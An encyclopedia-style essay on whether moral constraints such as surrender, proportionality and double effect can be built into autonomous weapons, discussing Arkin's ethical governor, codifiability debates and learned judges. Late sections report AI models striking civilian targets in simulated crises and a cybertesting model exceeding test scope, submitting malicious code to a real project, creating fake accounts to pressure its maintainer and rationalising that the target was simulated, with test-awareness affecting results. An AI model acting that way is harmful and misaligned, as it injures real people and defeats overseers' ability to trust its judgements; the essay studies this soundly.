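# Whether moral constraints such as intention and human dignity can be built into autonomous weapons

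## Autonomous weapons, moral constraints and design specifications

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The simplest examples are old. A naval contact mine, for instance, explodes when a hull touches it, with nobody making the decision at that moment. Recent examples carry cameras and image-recognition software. As the software has improved, philosophers, lawyers and engineers have argued over whether it could also incorporate the moral rules that bind soldiers.

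Some of those rules concern the amount of harm an attack does. Others forbid killing a prisoner, aiming at civilians or treating a person as a mere thing, even when doing so would result in fewer deaths. It seems a computer could apply the rules about amounts of harm, at least given good estimates. It is much less clear what it would take to build the other rules into a machine, or whether they do more good as guidance for the people who design, approve and launch it.

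### How an autonomous weapon attacks

This definition is close to the one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war. According to the ICRC, sensor readings and a "target profile" determine the target after launch, in place of a person's choice. The readings may measure heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals, and the profile is a general description of the kind of thing to strike. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

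An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. Mines qualify, and so do the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles. A drone does not qualify merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target a pilot has already picked. An off switch does not exclude a weapon from the definition. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone. A commander can turn it off, but while it is on, the gun selects the targets and shoots them. The UN expert group in Geneva recorded its understanding in 2026 that a weapon can still fall within the definition when people chose the category of targets in advance.

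Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes a complete attack by the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The Harpy is a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area while it searches, and it needs no advance information about where any target is. Its receiver picks up radar emissions, and it classifies each signal by comparing it with a stored library of the signatures of hostile air-defence radars. It "chooses" a target only in the sense that an emitter becomes the target if its signal matches closely enough. The Harpy then dives on the emitter, but breaks off if the radar goes silent first. People decided beforehand that active enemy radars are lawful targets, filled the library, and set how close a match has to be.

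Cameras make the classifying step harder. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, has a mode that learns what a type of target looks like before the strike and then searches its camera image for something similar. As Sari explains in a Lieber Institute essay, such a system relies on proxies, measurable features that stand in for the ones the law is about. A rocket launcher is a lawful target because of what it does for the enemy's army, but a camera picks up its outline. An object with that outline is usually a launcher, but it may be an ice-cream van.

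### What these weapons can do in 2026

Armed forces still use most autonomous weapons for narrow tasks. The ICRC reports that they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in position, and almost all have a human supervisor who can cancel an attack. Mines are the main exception, and armies have used them far less carefully.

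The war in Ukraine is departing from this pattern. Both sides already had drones with "last mile" AI, in which a pilot selects the target and software takes over the final approach. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the range of onboard target recognition grew from 300 metres to about one kilometre on average in combat, and up to two in the best conditions. The next step is to remove the pilot. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for the New York Times on a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. Once close, it selected its own exact target, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

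The account comes from Ukrainian officers and examiners, who are hardly neutral, but fairly good physical evidence supports it. The drones had no antennas through which a pilot could have steered them. They carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and the examiners could read its unencrypted code. Nvidia confirmed the identity of the modules that the Times photographed in two recovered drones. But the three deaths are not a case of software selecting a human being as its target, because people picked the gas station and the drone crashed into a wall on its way in. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) does relay a claim of software targeting people. It reports that around mid-2024 Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" allegedly killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar with no human oversight, which was still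 unconfirmed in August 2026.

Cheap hardware can now recognise kinds of objects, such as propane tanks or trucks, and steer a warhead into them. The moral rules address the separate question of whether anyone may attack those objects.

### Constraints and the minimising of harm

A deontological constraint is a moral rule that forbids a kind of act even when doing it would lead to a better outcome. The standard illustration is a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) calls Transplant. Five patients will die unless they receive organs, and a surgeon could save them all by killing a healthy sixth patient and using that patient's organs. A rule that simply minimises harm would require the surgeon to kill, because one person would die instead of five. Most people think this would be murder, and a constraint against killing the innocent forbids it. The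 military counterpart would be a commander who could end a siege early, with fewer deaths overall, by shelling the defenders' families.

Let *D*(*a*) be the expected number of deaths from an action *a*. A minimising rule picks the available action with the smallest *D*(*a*). A constrained rule first excludes every action of the forbidden kind, however small its *D*(*a*), and then compares the rest. In Transplant, *D* is 1 for killing and 5 for refraining, but the constrained rule excludes killing before comparing deaths.

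A programmer might try to get the same effect by adding a penalty to the count, say 10 extra deaths for each deliberate killing of an innocent. Killing then scores 11 and refraining scores 5, so the program refrains because it picks the lower score. With twelve patients to save, refraining would score 12 and the program would kill. Any finite penalty is outweighed once enough lives are at stake. That may suit someone who thinks constraints can be overridden in such cases, but it cannot reproduce a constraint that never yields. Counting violations instead of deaths does not help either. On the familiar deontological view, one may not commit a murder even to prevent five other people from each committing one, whereas a program that minimised the total number of murders would commit the one to prevent the five.

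The laws of war contain rules of both sorts. *Distinction* allows attackers to target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature, while others, such as a civilian truck carrying troops to the front, are military only temporarily. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. It requires weighing the two, but not causing the least harm possible. A person who is *hors de combat*, out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or illness, is not a lawful target, however useful the death would be.

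### What a design specification has to do

A design specification is a requirement stated precisely enough that engineers can build a system to meet it and test whether the system does. For example, a weapon might be required to attack only an emitter whose signal matches a library entry with at least 95 per cent confidence, and to break off if the signal stops. To serve as a specification, a rule has to meet three conditions. The machine must be able to determine from its sensor readings and stored data whether the rule applies. The rule must yield an answer, attack or hold, for every combination of those inputs. And somebody must be able to test the system's compliance before use, on trial cases with agreed right answers.

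The radar rule does well on all of this. The rule against attacking someone who is surrendering is harder to implement because sensor readings can be ambiguous. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire; to a sensor, the two movements could look much alike. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy line to get help. Better sensors would presumably resolve some of these cases. But even perfect detection of a white flag would not settle whether it signals surrender, because the rule does not say. Canada and the United States treat the flag as a request to talk, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender.

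Proportionality is hard to write into software because the rule prohibits "excessive" civilian harm without defining a ratio. Someone would first have to decide how much civilian harm the destruction of a given radar can justify. They would also have to decide whether to measure the military advantage of each strike or of the whole operation, a question on which governments have long disagreed. If engineers picked the numbers, the program would always return an answer, but that answer would depend on judgements about war that the engineers had made months earlier, without knowing the circumstances of the strike.

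Systems that learn are the hardest to test. Conventional software follows steps that a programmer wrote, but a trained recogniser derives its own rules from patterns in many examples, and nobody can fully predict what it will do. If the system stops learning before deployment, testers can still measure how often it errs on trial images, and that error rate is informative to the extent that the battlefield resembles the trials. If it keeps learning after activation, the weapon may no longer behave as it did in testing. The ICRC regards such unpredictable weapons as probably indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already illegal.

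A heuristic is much less demanding than a specification. It is a simple rule that guides judgement well in most cases without defining what is right. "Don't shoot anyone with their hands up" is a good heuristic for infantry. A soldier who has learned it understands its purpose, and will also spare an unconscious enemy whose hands are not raised. Suppose engineers define "hands up" exactly, by the angle of the arms, and make this the weapon's only rule about surrender. The weapon will spare everyone whose arms are at that angle and will attack the unconscious soldier. The rewritten rule may well meet all the conditions for a specification, but it is now a rule about arm position, and anyone who defends it has to show how often, and for whom, arm position fails to indicate whether someone is surrendering.

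### Where a constraint can sit

The most literal way to build in a constraint is to put it in the machine's decision rule, the procedure that turns inputs into a choice of action. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed doing this with an "ethical governor", a software layer that would veto unlawful strikes. Such a constraint has to be a full design specification, because nobody is present to decide what it leaves open.

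Designers can also respect a constraint by limiting what a weapon can target. A weapon whose only sensor is a radar receiver cannot pick out a person as its target, so it needs no rule for reading gestures, although the crew beside the radar may die in the explosion. The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that attack people directly, which would make this sort of restriction general. Legal review also takes place at the design stage, and the people who conduct it can apply a rule that no engineer could code. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, must determine whether the law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They must repeat the review if a software change alters how the weapon selects its targets.

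People still decide whether to use the weapon. A commander can keep to a constraint by launching only where the weapon is unlikely to break it, such as over open sea for one hour with no civilian ships in range. The Zaporizhzhia attack went wrong at this point, regardless of the software's rules, because people had sent the drone to a gas station. A more accurate recogniser would have found the propane tanks more reliably without making the attack any more permissible.

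How much of the legal and moral work can be handed to the machine is disputed. The ICRC holds that human beings must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the commander must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period, would be lawful. Sari rejects this in a Lieber Institute essay, arguing that verifying a target involves gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that this particular object is the one to attack. No particular object has been identified at activation, so the last step has to happen later, when only the machine is there to do it. Taken strictly, the ICRC's position would therefore outlaw every autonomous weapon, including those the ICRC is willing to allow.

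Sari seems right about who does the confirming, but this does not clearly refute the ICRC, which accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks and could count matching signatures as one of them. The disagreement makes little practical difference for the Harpy, because an enemy air-defence radar is a fairly stable kind of target and people can answer the legal question about it before launch. It matters a great deal for human targets, because a soldier can pass from lawful target to protected person within seconds. If that happens after launch, only the machine could register the change. Sari's least demanding remedy is a weapon that disengages whenever an attack would raise a question beyond its abilities. Such a weapon would be safer but, as Sari concedes, much less useful.

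### Whose intention

Several of the constraints refer to intention, which here means what someone sets out to bring about, either as an end or as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intention from belief, risk and cause. A person can foresee, risk or cause a death without intending it, and can intend a death that never happens. People arguing about autonomous weapons often don't specify whose intention they mean, which could be the target's, the commander's or the machine's.

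Whether an attack is lawful can depend on the target's intention, as it does in cases of surrender. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief remains protected if the motive is private gain, but a theft meant to help the other side counts as taking part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack the thief for as long as it lasts. A camera might record the same movements in both cases. A building can also become a military objective because of what the enemy plans to do with it.

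The doctrine of double effect holds that harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible even where intending the same harm would not be. The intention it concerns is the commander's, which lies outside the weapon. The examiners in Zaporizhzhia could read in the drone's code which objects it had learned to attack, but not why anyone had sent it to a gas station, and Kramer reports that the reason remains unclear. An officer who wanted to deny fuel to army trucks could have loaded the same program as one who wanted to terrify the town. Designers could require the commander to enter a purpose before launch, but the machine could not check whether the entry was honest.

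Engineers can inspect a program's stored goals and planned steps far more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a commander's mind, so they have something definite to test. But they cannot tell by inspection whether a stored goal is an intention in the sense the moral constraints require. The Harpy has a radar as its target and a procedure for reaching it, but it would still be odd to accuse it of meaning to harm the radar's crew.

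## Writing moral rules into weapon software

Between about 2007 and 2012, Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked out the ethical governor in some detail, and the US Army helped to pay for it. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Arkin hoped that robots would one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Routledge advertises his 2009 book with the promise that the first steps towards such robots are "within reach in the future". Arkin was more guarded in the 2007 report that introduced the architecture, where he called these steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in a conclusion partly reprinted by Schneier (2008) in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

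### The ethical governor

The governor is a separate module between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and the hardware that carries them out. When the controller proposes to fire, the governor either passes the command on or blocks it. If it blocks the command, it reports the reason to the operator.

Its rules are short data records. Each one gives the type of rule (prohibition or obligation), its origin, whether it is active on the current mission, and the logical condition under which it applies. Prohibitions from the laws of war go into a long-term store, which nobody can alter without two-key permission. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force on a given mission, go into a short-term store. One prohibition in the prototype applies whenever the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark.

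Other software first has to turn sensor readings into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility". It labels each object, for example as a combatant, and attaches a degree of certainty. People set the minimum certainty for each label before the mission. The test for opening fire then runs as follows:

1. People must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, there must be a military need, and the target's label must reach the minimum certainty.
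2. The governor checks every active prohibition, and blocks the shot if the condition of even one is true.
3. It checks the obligations, and blocks the shot if no rule of engagement requires an attack on this target.
4. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to others, and blocks the shot if that harm is still too great.

A proposed shot passes the second and third steps only if no active prohibition applies to it and at least one active obligation does. If the rules don't mention a situation, the weapon holds its fire. This is the structure of a constrained rule, so the logical form of a deontological constraint is easy to program, but the conditions it operates on, such as "has surrendered", take work.

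The last step assesses proportionality. The prototype stored figures for each weapon. A 500-pound guided bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and a radius of 20 feet. A table then set the acceptable level of collateral damage according to the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Arkin's group stressed that the values were hypothetical. Still, the table shows what coding the word "excessive" involves. Because "high" was the highest category, no civilian toll would count as excessive for a top-priority target, which is not what the law provides.

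The group tested the governor in a simulator, on a drone armed with Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where the orders allowed attacks. The governor blocked the shot because a cultural landmark was close to the target. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The rules of engagement required attacks on convoys, so the governor searched for a release point. It found one where a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, though the bomb might have killed anyone in the taxi.

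Both runs came out as the designers intended, which is evidence that the logic works when it is given true statements about the scene. In these runs, the simulator supplied those statements. Arkin's group said that accurate target identification was a major assumption of the research.

The cemetery run also depended on a proxy, the target's nearness to a landmark. The coded rule blocked any shot at a target near a landmark, whatever the weapon, although the law protects cultural property and not soldiers who happen to be standing near it. The rule would therefore have protected soldiers digging trenches among the graves as well as the mourners. It would not have protected the mourners if the funeral had taken place in an open field.

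It is unclear whether any army developed the design further. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that only the US Defense Department could say whether it meant to use the governor. The group later adapted the idea for health-care robots.

### Coding only the clear prohibitions

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, have proposed a more modest system they call "minimally-just AI". A minimally-just weapon would recognise only a few things that nobody may attack, such as a vehicle bearing a red cross or a person clearly signalling surrender, and would not strike them. People could still choose the targets, as they do for an ordinary guided missile. A "maximally-just" machine, by contrast, would work out both what it may attack and what it may not, much as the governor is supposed to.

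Software that stops a missile from hitting a building marked with a red cross is attractive because its failures leave the people inside no worse off, unless commanders take bigger risks because they trust the veto. If the missile's camera misses the red cross, the missile does what it would have done without the software. If the camera sees a red cross that isn't there, the attacker loses a shot. A rule about emblems is also a fairly good design specification, since a camera can detect an emblem and testers can agree on whether a picture contains one. An enemy could paint red crosses on its tanks, but that is already illegal, and armies face the same trick today.

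Most of the people the constraints protect carry no emblem, which limits the minimal proposal. This matters less when a person picks the target, because that person has some positive reason to think it lawful and the software only adds a check. In a weapon that selects its own targets, software must also supply the positive reason, and the absence of a red cross is not a reason to attack someone. The proposal therefore improves guided weapons more clearly than it justifies autonomous ones.

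### The argument from codifiability

In an interview with the robotics site Robohub, Arkin explained that the logic behind this work "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". Many philosophers doubt that the rules are explicit enough. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave the best-known version of the objection in 2015, and Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, directed a similar one at the governor itself. The target of both is *codifiability*, the claim that a list of rules, applied without further judgement, can capture correct moral judgement. The argument has four steps:

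1. To attack only when it is permissible, a weapon that selects its own targets needs correct moral judgements, or something that reliably matches them.
2. No list of rules, applied without further judgement, captures correct moral judgement.
3. A computer program can only apply rules, without further judgement.
4. So a weapon under the control of a program will sometimes attack wrongly, and a longer list of rules will not cure this.

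The conclusion that nobody should use such weapons requires the further premise that these errors rule the weapons out even if soldiers make more such errors. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also made a separate argument, that a machine cannot act for the right reasons.

Sparrow supports the second step by arguing that utilitarian and Kantian systems are only sketches of the judgements that well-informed people make about cases, and that those judgements depend heavily on context. Applying even the sketches takes judgement, because a Kantian has to work out which principles are relevant and what to do when they clash. In another of Sparrow's examples, intentionally killing someone is murder unless both people are combatants in a war, the killer acts in self-defence, or a court has imposed the sentence after a fair trial. To follow a rule against murder, a machine would have to track intention,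 legitimacy and justice, which sensors don't measure.

Proportionality is a more military example. According to Sparrow, the number of civilian deaths an attack may permissibly cause depends on what destroying the target would achieve, what other ways there are to attack it or reach the same objective, which weapons are available, and what would happen if the attacker waited, which depends on whether another chance will come. Arkin's table reduces all of these factors to a number from 1 to 5.

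Sparrow concedes that the first step is weaker than it looks. A weapon that hunts submarines, fights other aircraft or fires back at artillery meets few civilians, and its targets have distinctive signatures. Sparrow writes that in those settings, the claim that machines will never reliably tell military from non-military objects "simply looks false". People can also make most of the moral judgements beforehand by setting the area and the type of target. But some judgements remain. A warship is no longer a threat if its guns are destroyed, or if its whole crew is needed to keep it afloat after it is holed below the waterline, yet its radar and infrared profile may be the same as before.

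Sari suggests that the weapon could refer hard cases to a person, or hold its fire when in doubt. Sparrow objects that spotting a hard case takes the same kind of judgement as deciding it, so a machine that we can't trust to decide hard cases can't be trusted to spot them. This seems too strong as a general claim. A Harpy does not attack when it finds no match for a radar signal in its library, and that takes no ethical judgement. But the objection does hold for cases that look easy and are not, such as Sparrow's example of decommissioned tanks that stand in playgrounds for children to climb on. A recogniser would identify one as a tank with very high confidence, so a rule about doubt would not apply.

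### Rote law, deliberative law and "good enough"

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, points out that whether a weapon can simply follow written law depends on what law is. On the *rote* conception, law is the literal and unbiased application of unambiguous rules. On the *deliberation* conception, it is an ongoing argument in which people propose inherently ambiguous rules, interpret them, and dispute whether they fit the case. The governor presupposes something close to the rote conception. If the deliberation conception is right about words like "excessive", a finished list of rules leaves out the interpretation and argument needed to apply them.

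MacIntosh, a philosopher who supports autonomous weapons, thinks machines could cope on either conception. MacIntosh imagines a computer that replaces a judge. It picks at random one of the interpretations that the two sides put forward, then searches past cases for premises that entail the corresponding verdict. If it finds none, it tries another interpretation. Readers who did not know about the random choice might find the judgment plausible. Many legal questions have several defensible answers, and no court is required to find a uniquely correct one. MacIntosh therefore concludes that machines can produce good enough law, partly because "good enough is all that law ever is".

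This is partly right. Critics sometimes hold machines to a standard of judgement that no court or military headquarters meets, and two conscientious commanders may disagree about whether a strike is proportionate. MacIntosh adds that people in legal institutions do limited jobs and make mistakes, and that nobody abolishes the courts for that reason. A robot, too, would need only enough competence for its own role. Software also doesn't get tired, frightened or vengeful, and programmers can write it without time pressure while others check it for bias.

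In a courtroom, however, two parties present the machine with interpretations, so someone speaks for the person who stands to lose, and a higher court can correct the result. A soldier in the view of a weapon's camera has no advocate and no appeal. Random choice would also mean that of two soldiers in the same condition, one might live and the other die. Rules also differ in how much latitude they allow. There may be many acceptable answers to how much damage to a village is excessive, but no defensible interpretation permits killing a prisoner.

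MacIntosh also leaves the hardest part, assessing the facts, to people. In a second example, a program sentences offenders according to their remorse, which a human interviewer has rated from one to ten. In a third, platoon leaders answer questions about the risk to civilians and the importance of the target, and a program called "WebGeneral" approves or refuses the mission. MacIntosh says that such a machine general would be easier to build than a machine soldier, because recognising objects is harder than applying principles to them. If so, these examples support using coded rules as an aid at headquarters, where people describe the facts, more than in a weapon that must describe the facts for itself. MacIntosh also grants that understanding the law includes knowing when to break it, and a machine that obeyed blindly would lack that knowledge.

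### The undecidability proof

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) set out to prove that there are moral choices that no computer can make correctly, even when one option is clearly right and all the information is available.

In one thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software that controls a railway switch. A robot must detain her while it checks whether any input would make the software send a trolley into a group of workers. The robot must keep her in custody if such an input exists and release her otherwise. It has the complete source code and unlimited time.

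The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem. No program *A* can determine, for every program *B* and every input *y*, whether *B* eventually stops on *y* or runs for ever. If such an *A* existed, one could write a program *A′* that takes the code of a program, uses *A* to predict whether that program stops when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, *A′* would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

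To apply this to the switch, Englert and colleagues construct, for any *B* and *y*, a switch program that reads an input of length *n* and simulates the first *n* steps of *B* on *y*. It takes the forbidden action only if *B* has stopped by then. Every run is short, so the program never hangs. But an input that makes it kill the workers exists if and only if *B* eventually stops on *y*. A robot that always judged such software correctly would solve the halting problem, so no such robot can exist.

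The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on two assumptions. The robot must be equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as every known digital computer is. It must also be right in every case, across an unlimited range of possible programs and inputs. Englert and colleagues make no claim about human guards, who might do no better, and they allow that the undecidable cases may be rare and contrived. Judging whether a man with his hands up is surrendering doesn't require predicting what an arbitrary program will eventually do. If a weapon misjudges him, the cause is far more likely to be that its sensors had a poor view or that it relied on a bad proxy for surrender.

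The problem is also asymmetric in a way that helps the defender of constraints. The robot can try inputs one after another, and if the code is malicious it will eventually find an input that proves it, but it cannot in general confirm that innocent code is innocent. Englert and colleagues give a military version, in which drones inspect the autopilots of driverless convoys and must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. A drone that fires only after finding an input that triggers the attack will never destroy an innocent convoy, although with a deadline it will let some guilty ones through. The proof shows that no drone can be guaranteed to stop all the guilty convoys and spare all the innocent ones, but a prohibition on killing the innocent requires only that it spare the innocent.

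The result arguably matters more for the people who review weapons. By the same reasoning, no general-purpose checker can determine, for every weapon's software, whether it will ever reach a forbidden instruction. Engineers can still write a particular program so that they can prove it never does. Englert and colleagues, who would rather nobody built these weapons, recommend that regulators require manufacturers to supply a specification, the software, and such a proof in a form that a computer can check. The proof covers only what the specification says, so someone still has to write "do not attack a person who has surrendered" in exact terms.

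### Surrender and hostile intent

If a target that the robot identified earlier has surrendered or been wounded, Arkin's algorithm has the governor reclassify it as a non-combatant and notify friendly troops to take a prisoner. That is the right response, but this part of the algorithm starts after surrender has been established. Additional Protocol I protects anyone whom an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. The phrase "should recognise" sets a standard of reasonable perception but doesn't list the signs by which to recognise such a person.

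One remedy is to make signs of surrender easier for machines to recognise. Engineers could program weapons to recognise white flags, and Sparrow discusses a convention under which all combatants would carry a "surrender beacon", a device that signals that they have stopped fighting. Its agreed meaning would avoid the ambiguity of gestures. An army could also specify the signal exactly and test every weapon against it, which it can't do with raised hands. Sparrow thinks the idea is more feasible for ships and vehicles than for individual soldiers. It would work only if the enemy issued beacons and the beacons survived the fighting, and soldiers might well fake the signal. Insurgents and conscripts without a beacon would still have the same right to surrender, but they would have no way to signal their surrender to the weapon.

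Neither flags nor beacons help someone who can't signal. Sparrow's example is an unconscious, gravely wounded soldier who has lost contact with his comrades. To a computer, he may look much like a soldier lying in ambush. If the two produce identical sensor readings, no program can use those readings to tell them apart, whether its rules are written or learned, and neither could a person who had only the same readings. When people do better, it is because they have more information, such as knowing that there was an explosion there an hour earlier or that nobody would set an ambush facing that way.

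A weapon could also gather more information before firing by waiting longer and taking more risk. Robots can be exposed to more danger than soldiers to be sure of a target, which Arkin counts among their advantages. A ground robot might follow the rule "never fire at a motionless person until that person raises a weapon". Ambushers would then get the first shot, but at a machine. The rule fits the law fairly well, since a person who is *hors de combat* loses protection by committing a hostile act. It is much less attractive if troops are walking behind the robot, or if the weapon is a one-way drone with ten minutes of battery left. It also doesn't protect a wounded soldier who is crawling, because it covers only motionless people.

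Hostile intent raises a similar difficulty. Carrying a rifle is poor evidence of it because, as Sparrow notes, men in many war zones carry weapons as a matter of honour. Soldiers at a checkpoint often shout a warning and watch the response to judge intent. A machine could also shout a warning, but it would have to interpret the response, and a frightened farmer who runs may look much like a fighter heading for cover.

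### Learning the concept from examples

The dispute so far has been about rules that people write, but a trained recogniser learns its rules from examples that people have labelled "surrendering" or "not surrendering". MacIntosh anticipated this in 2016, suggesting that a robot might learn to copy "our unsystematised moral reflexes" even if nobody can state the procedure behind them.

This undermines the third step of the codifiability argument. A trained network follows rules of arithmetic, but nobody has given it a written rule about surrender. It may still be able to learn a concept that is hard to codify, and people presumably learn such concepts in much the same way, from cases and corrections. Sparrow would answer that copying outward verdicts is not the same as understanding what murder means. That may be so, but a soldier who is trying to surrender mainly needs the weapon not to fire.

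A system that learns from examples may learn the wrong concept, because a set of examples can fit more than one. If nearly everyone who surrenders in the training pictures is standing with raised arms, the system may learn to detect raised arms. Engineers who would never have written such a crude rule could end up with it anyway, and they couldn't find it by reading the code. More varied examples reduce this risk, but they don't help where labellers disagree, as armies do about the white flag. For proportionality, there are hardly any agreed answers to learn from.

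Large language models have absorbed a good deal of the law of war from their training text. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations, such as advice on targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused more than 98 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave explanatory refusals at a rate of 80 per cent. These prompts were an easy test because they openly asked for obviously illegal help.

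*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, acted when they played states in 90 simulated crises across three regions, choosing actions turn by turn. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for simulated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

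GPT-4o was tested in both experiments. It almost always refused when asked for a war crime, but it selected civilian targets when running a simulated war. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks were very different and a model may respond to a simulated war as it would to a game. Drinkall does not claim to predict how specially adapted military systems would behave, and newer models have since replaced all three. More recent benchmarks, including *ARMOR 2025* (2026) and *WARBENCH* (2026), are designed for military settings. *WARBENCH* tests models under situational stress for blind spots about international law, which seems a better test than a direct question.

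### When the judgement does not control the action

A case outside warfare offers a much more direct comparison. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst of them, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

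In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then examined whether the model had simply failed to realise that the maintainer was a real person. They took the progress summary the model was working from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. From each edited summary, they let the model continue the task in a simulation with no internet connection, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

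After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every observed run. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three runs out of 25. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that the attack would do real harm. The size of this gap between the models' answers and actions depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

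Mythos 5 often got around its own judgement by asserting, on bad grounds, that its target was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid justifications that the researchers identified supported letting the attack proceed. A weapon with the same tendency could keep the rule against attacking civilians and still attack them, by wrongly concluding that they were not civilians.

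This was a hacking test of a general-purpose model, so its attack rates should not be taken as estimates for a drone. But it shows that a model's correct answers to questions about harm can be nearly useless as evidence of how it will act. For concepts like surrender, where people mostly agree on clear cases, the difficulty has largely shifted from writing the rule to verifying that the machine follows it. It has shifted much less for proportionality, because there is still no agreed rule to verify.

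In this light, the governor looks more useful as an architecture than as a list of rules. Arkin's design sent every command to fire through a module that checked it. Engineers could keep that gate and replace the handwritten conditions with a learned judge, a separate model that uses the sensor data to answer one question, such as whether the person is surrendering. The results of Järviniemi and colleagues give some reason to separate the judge from the model pursuing the mission, since the models they tested often judged better when questioned outside the task than while carrying it out. A judge with a veto might have stopped many of those attacks. It would have to work from the raw data, because a summary by the model pursuing the mission could already contain a mistake that favors attacking. Two models with similar training might also make the same mistake independently.

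Formal verification could then prove that no command to fire reaches the hardware without the judge's approval, but not that the judge is right about whether a person is surrendering, because there is no exact definition of surrender to check its answer against. Reviewers would have to rely on trials, which may be misleading if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In the UK AISI investigation, only one of the seven models, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, and the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested.

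## Intended harm and foreseen harm

To recognise surrender, software has to classify the person in front of the camera. The doctrine of double effect depends on something no camera can record, namely how a death relates to the purpose of the attack. Its usual source is Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence, provided the aim is to stay alive and the force is no greater than necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a later version by Joseph Mangan, who in 1949 allowed an act with both a good and a bad effect on four conditions:

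1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that attackers who foresee civilian deaths must accept extra risk, or forgo some of the attack's benefit, to limit those deaths.

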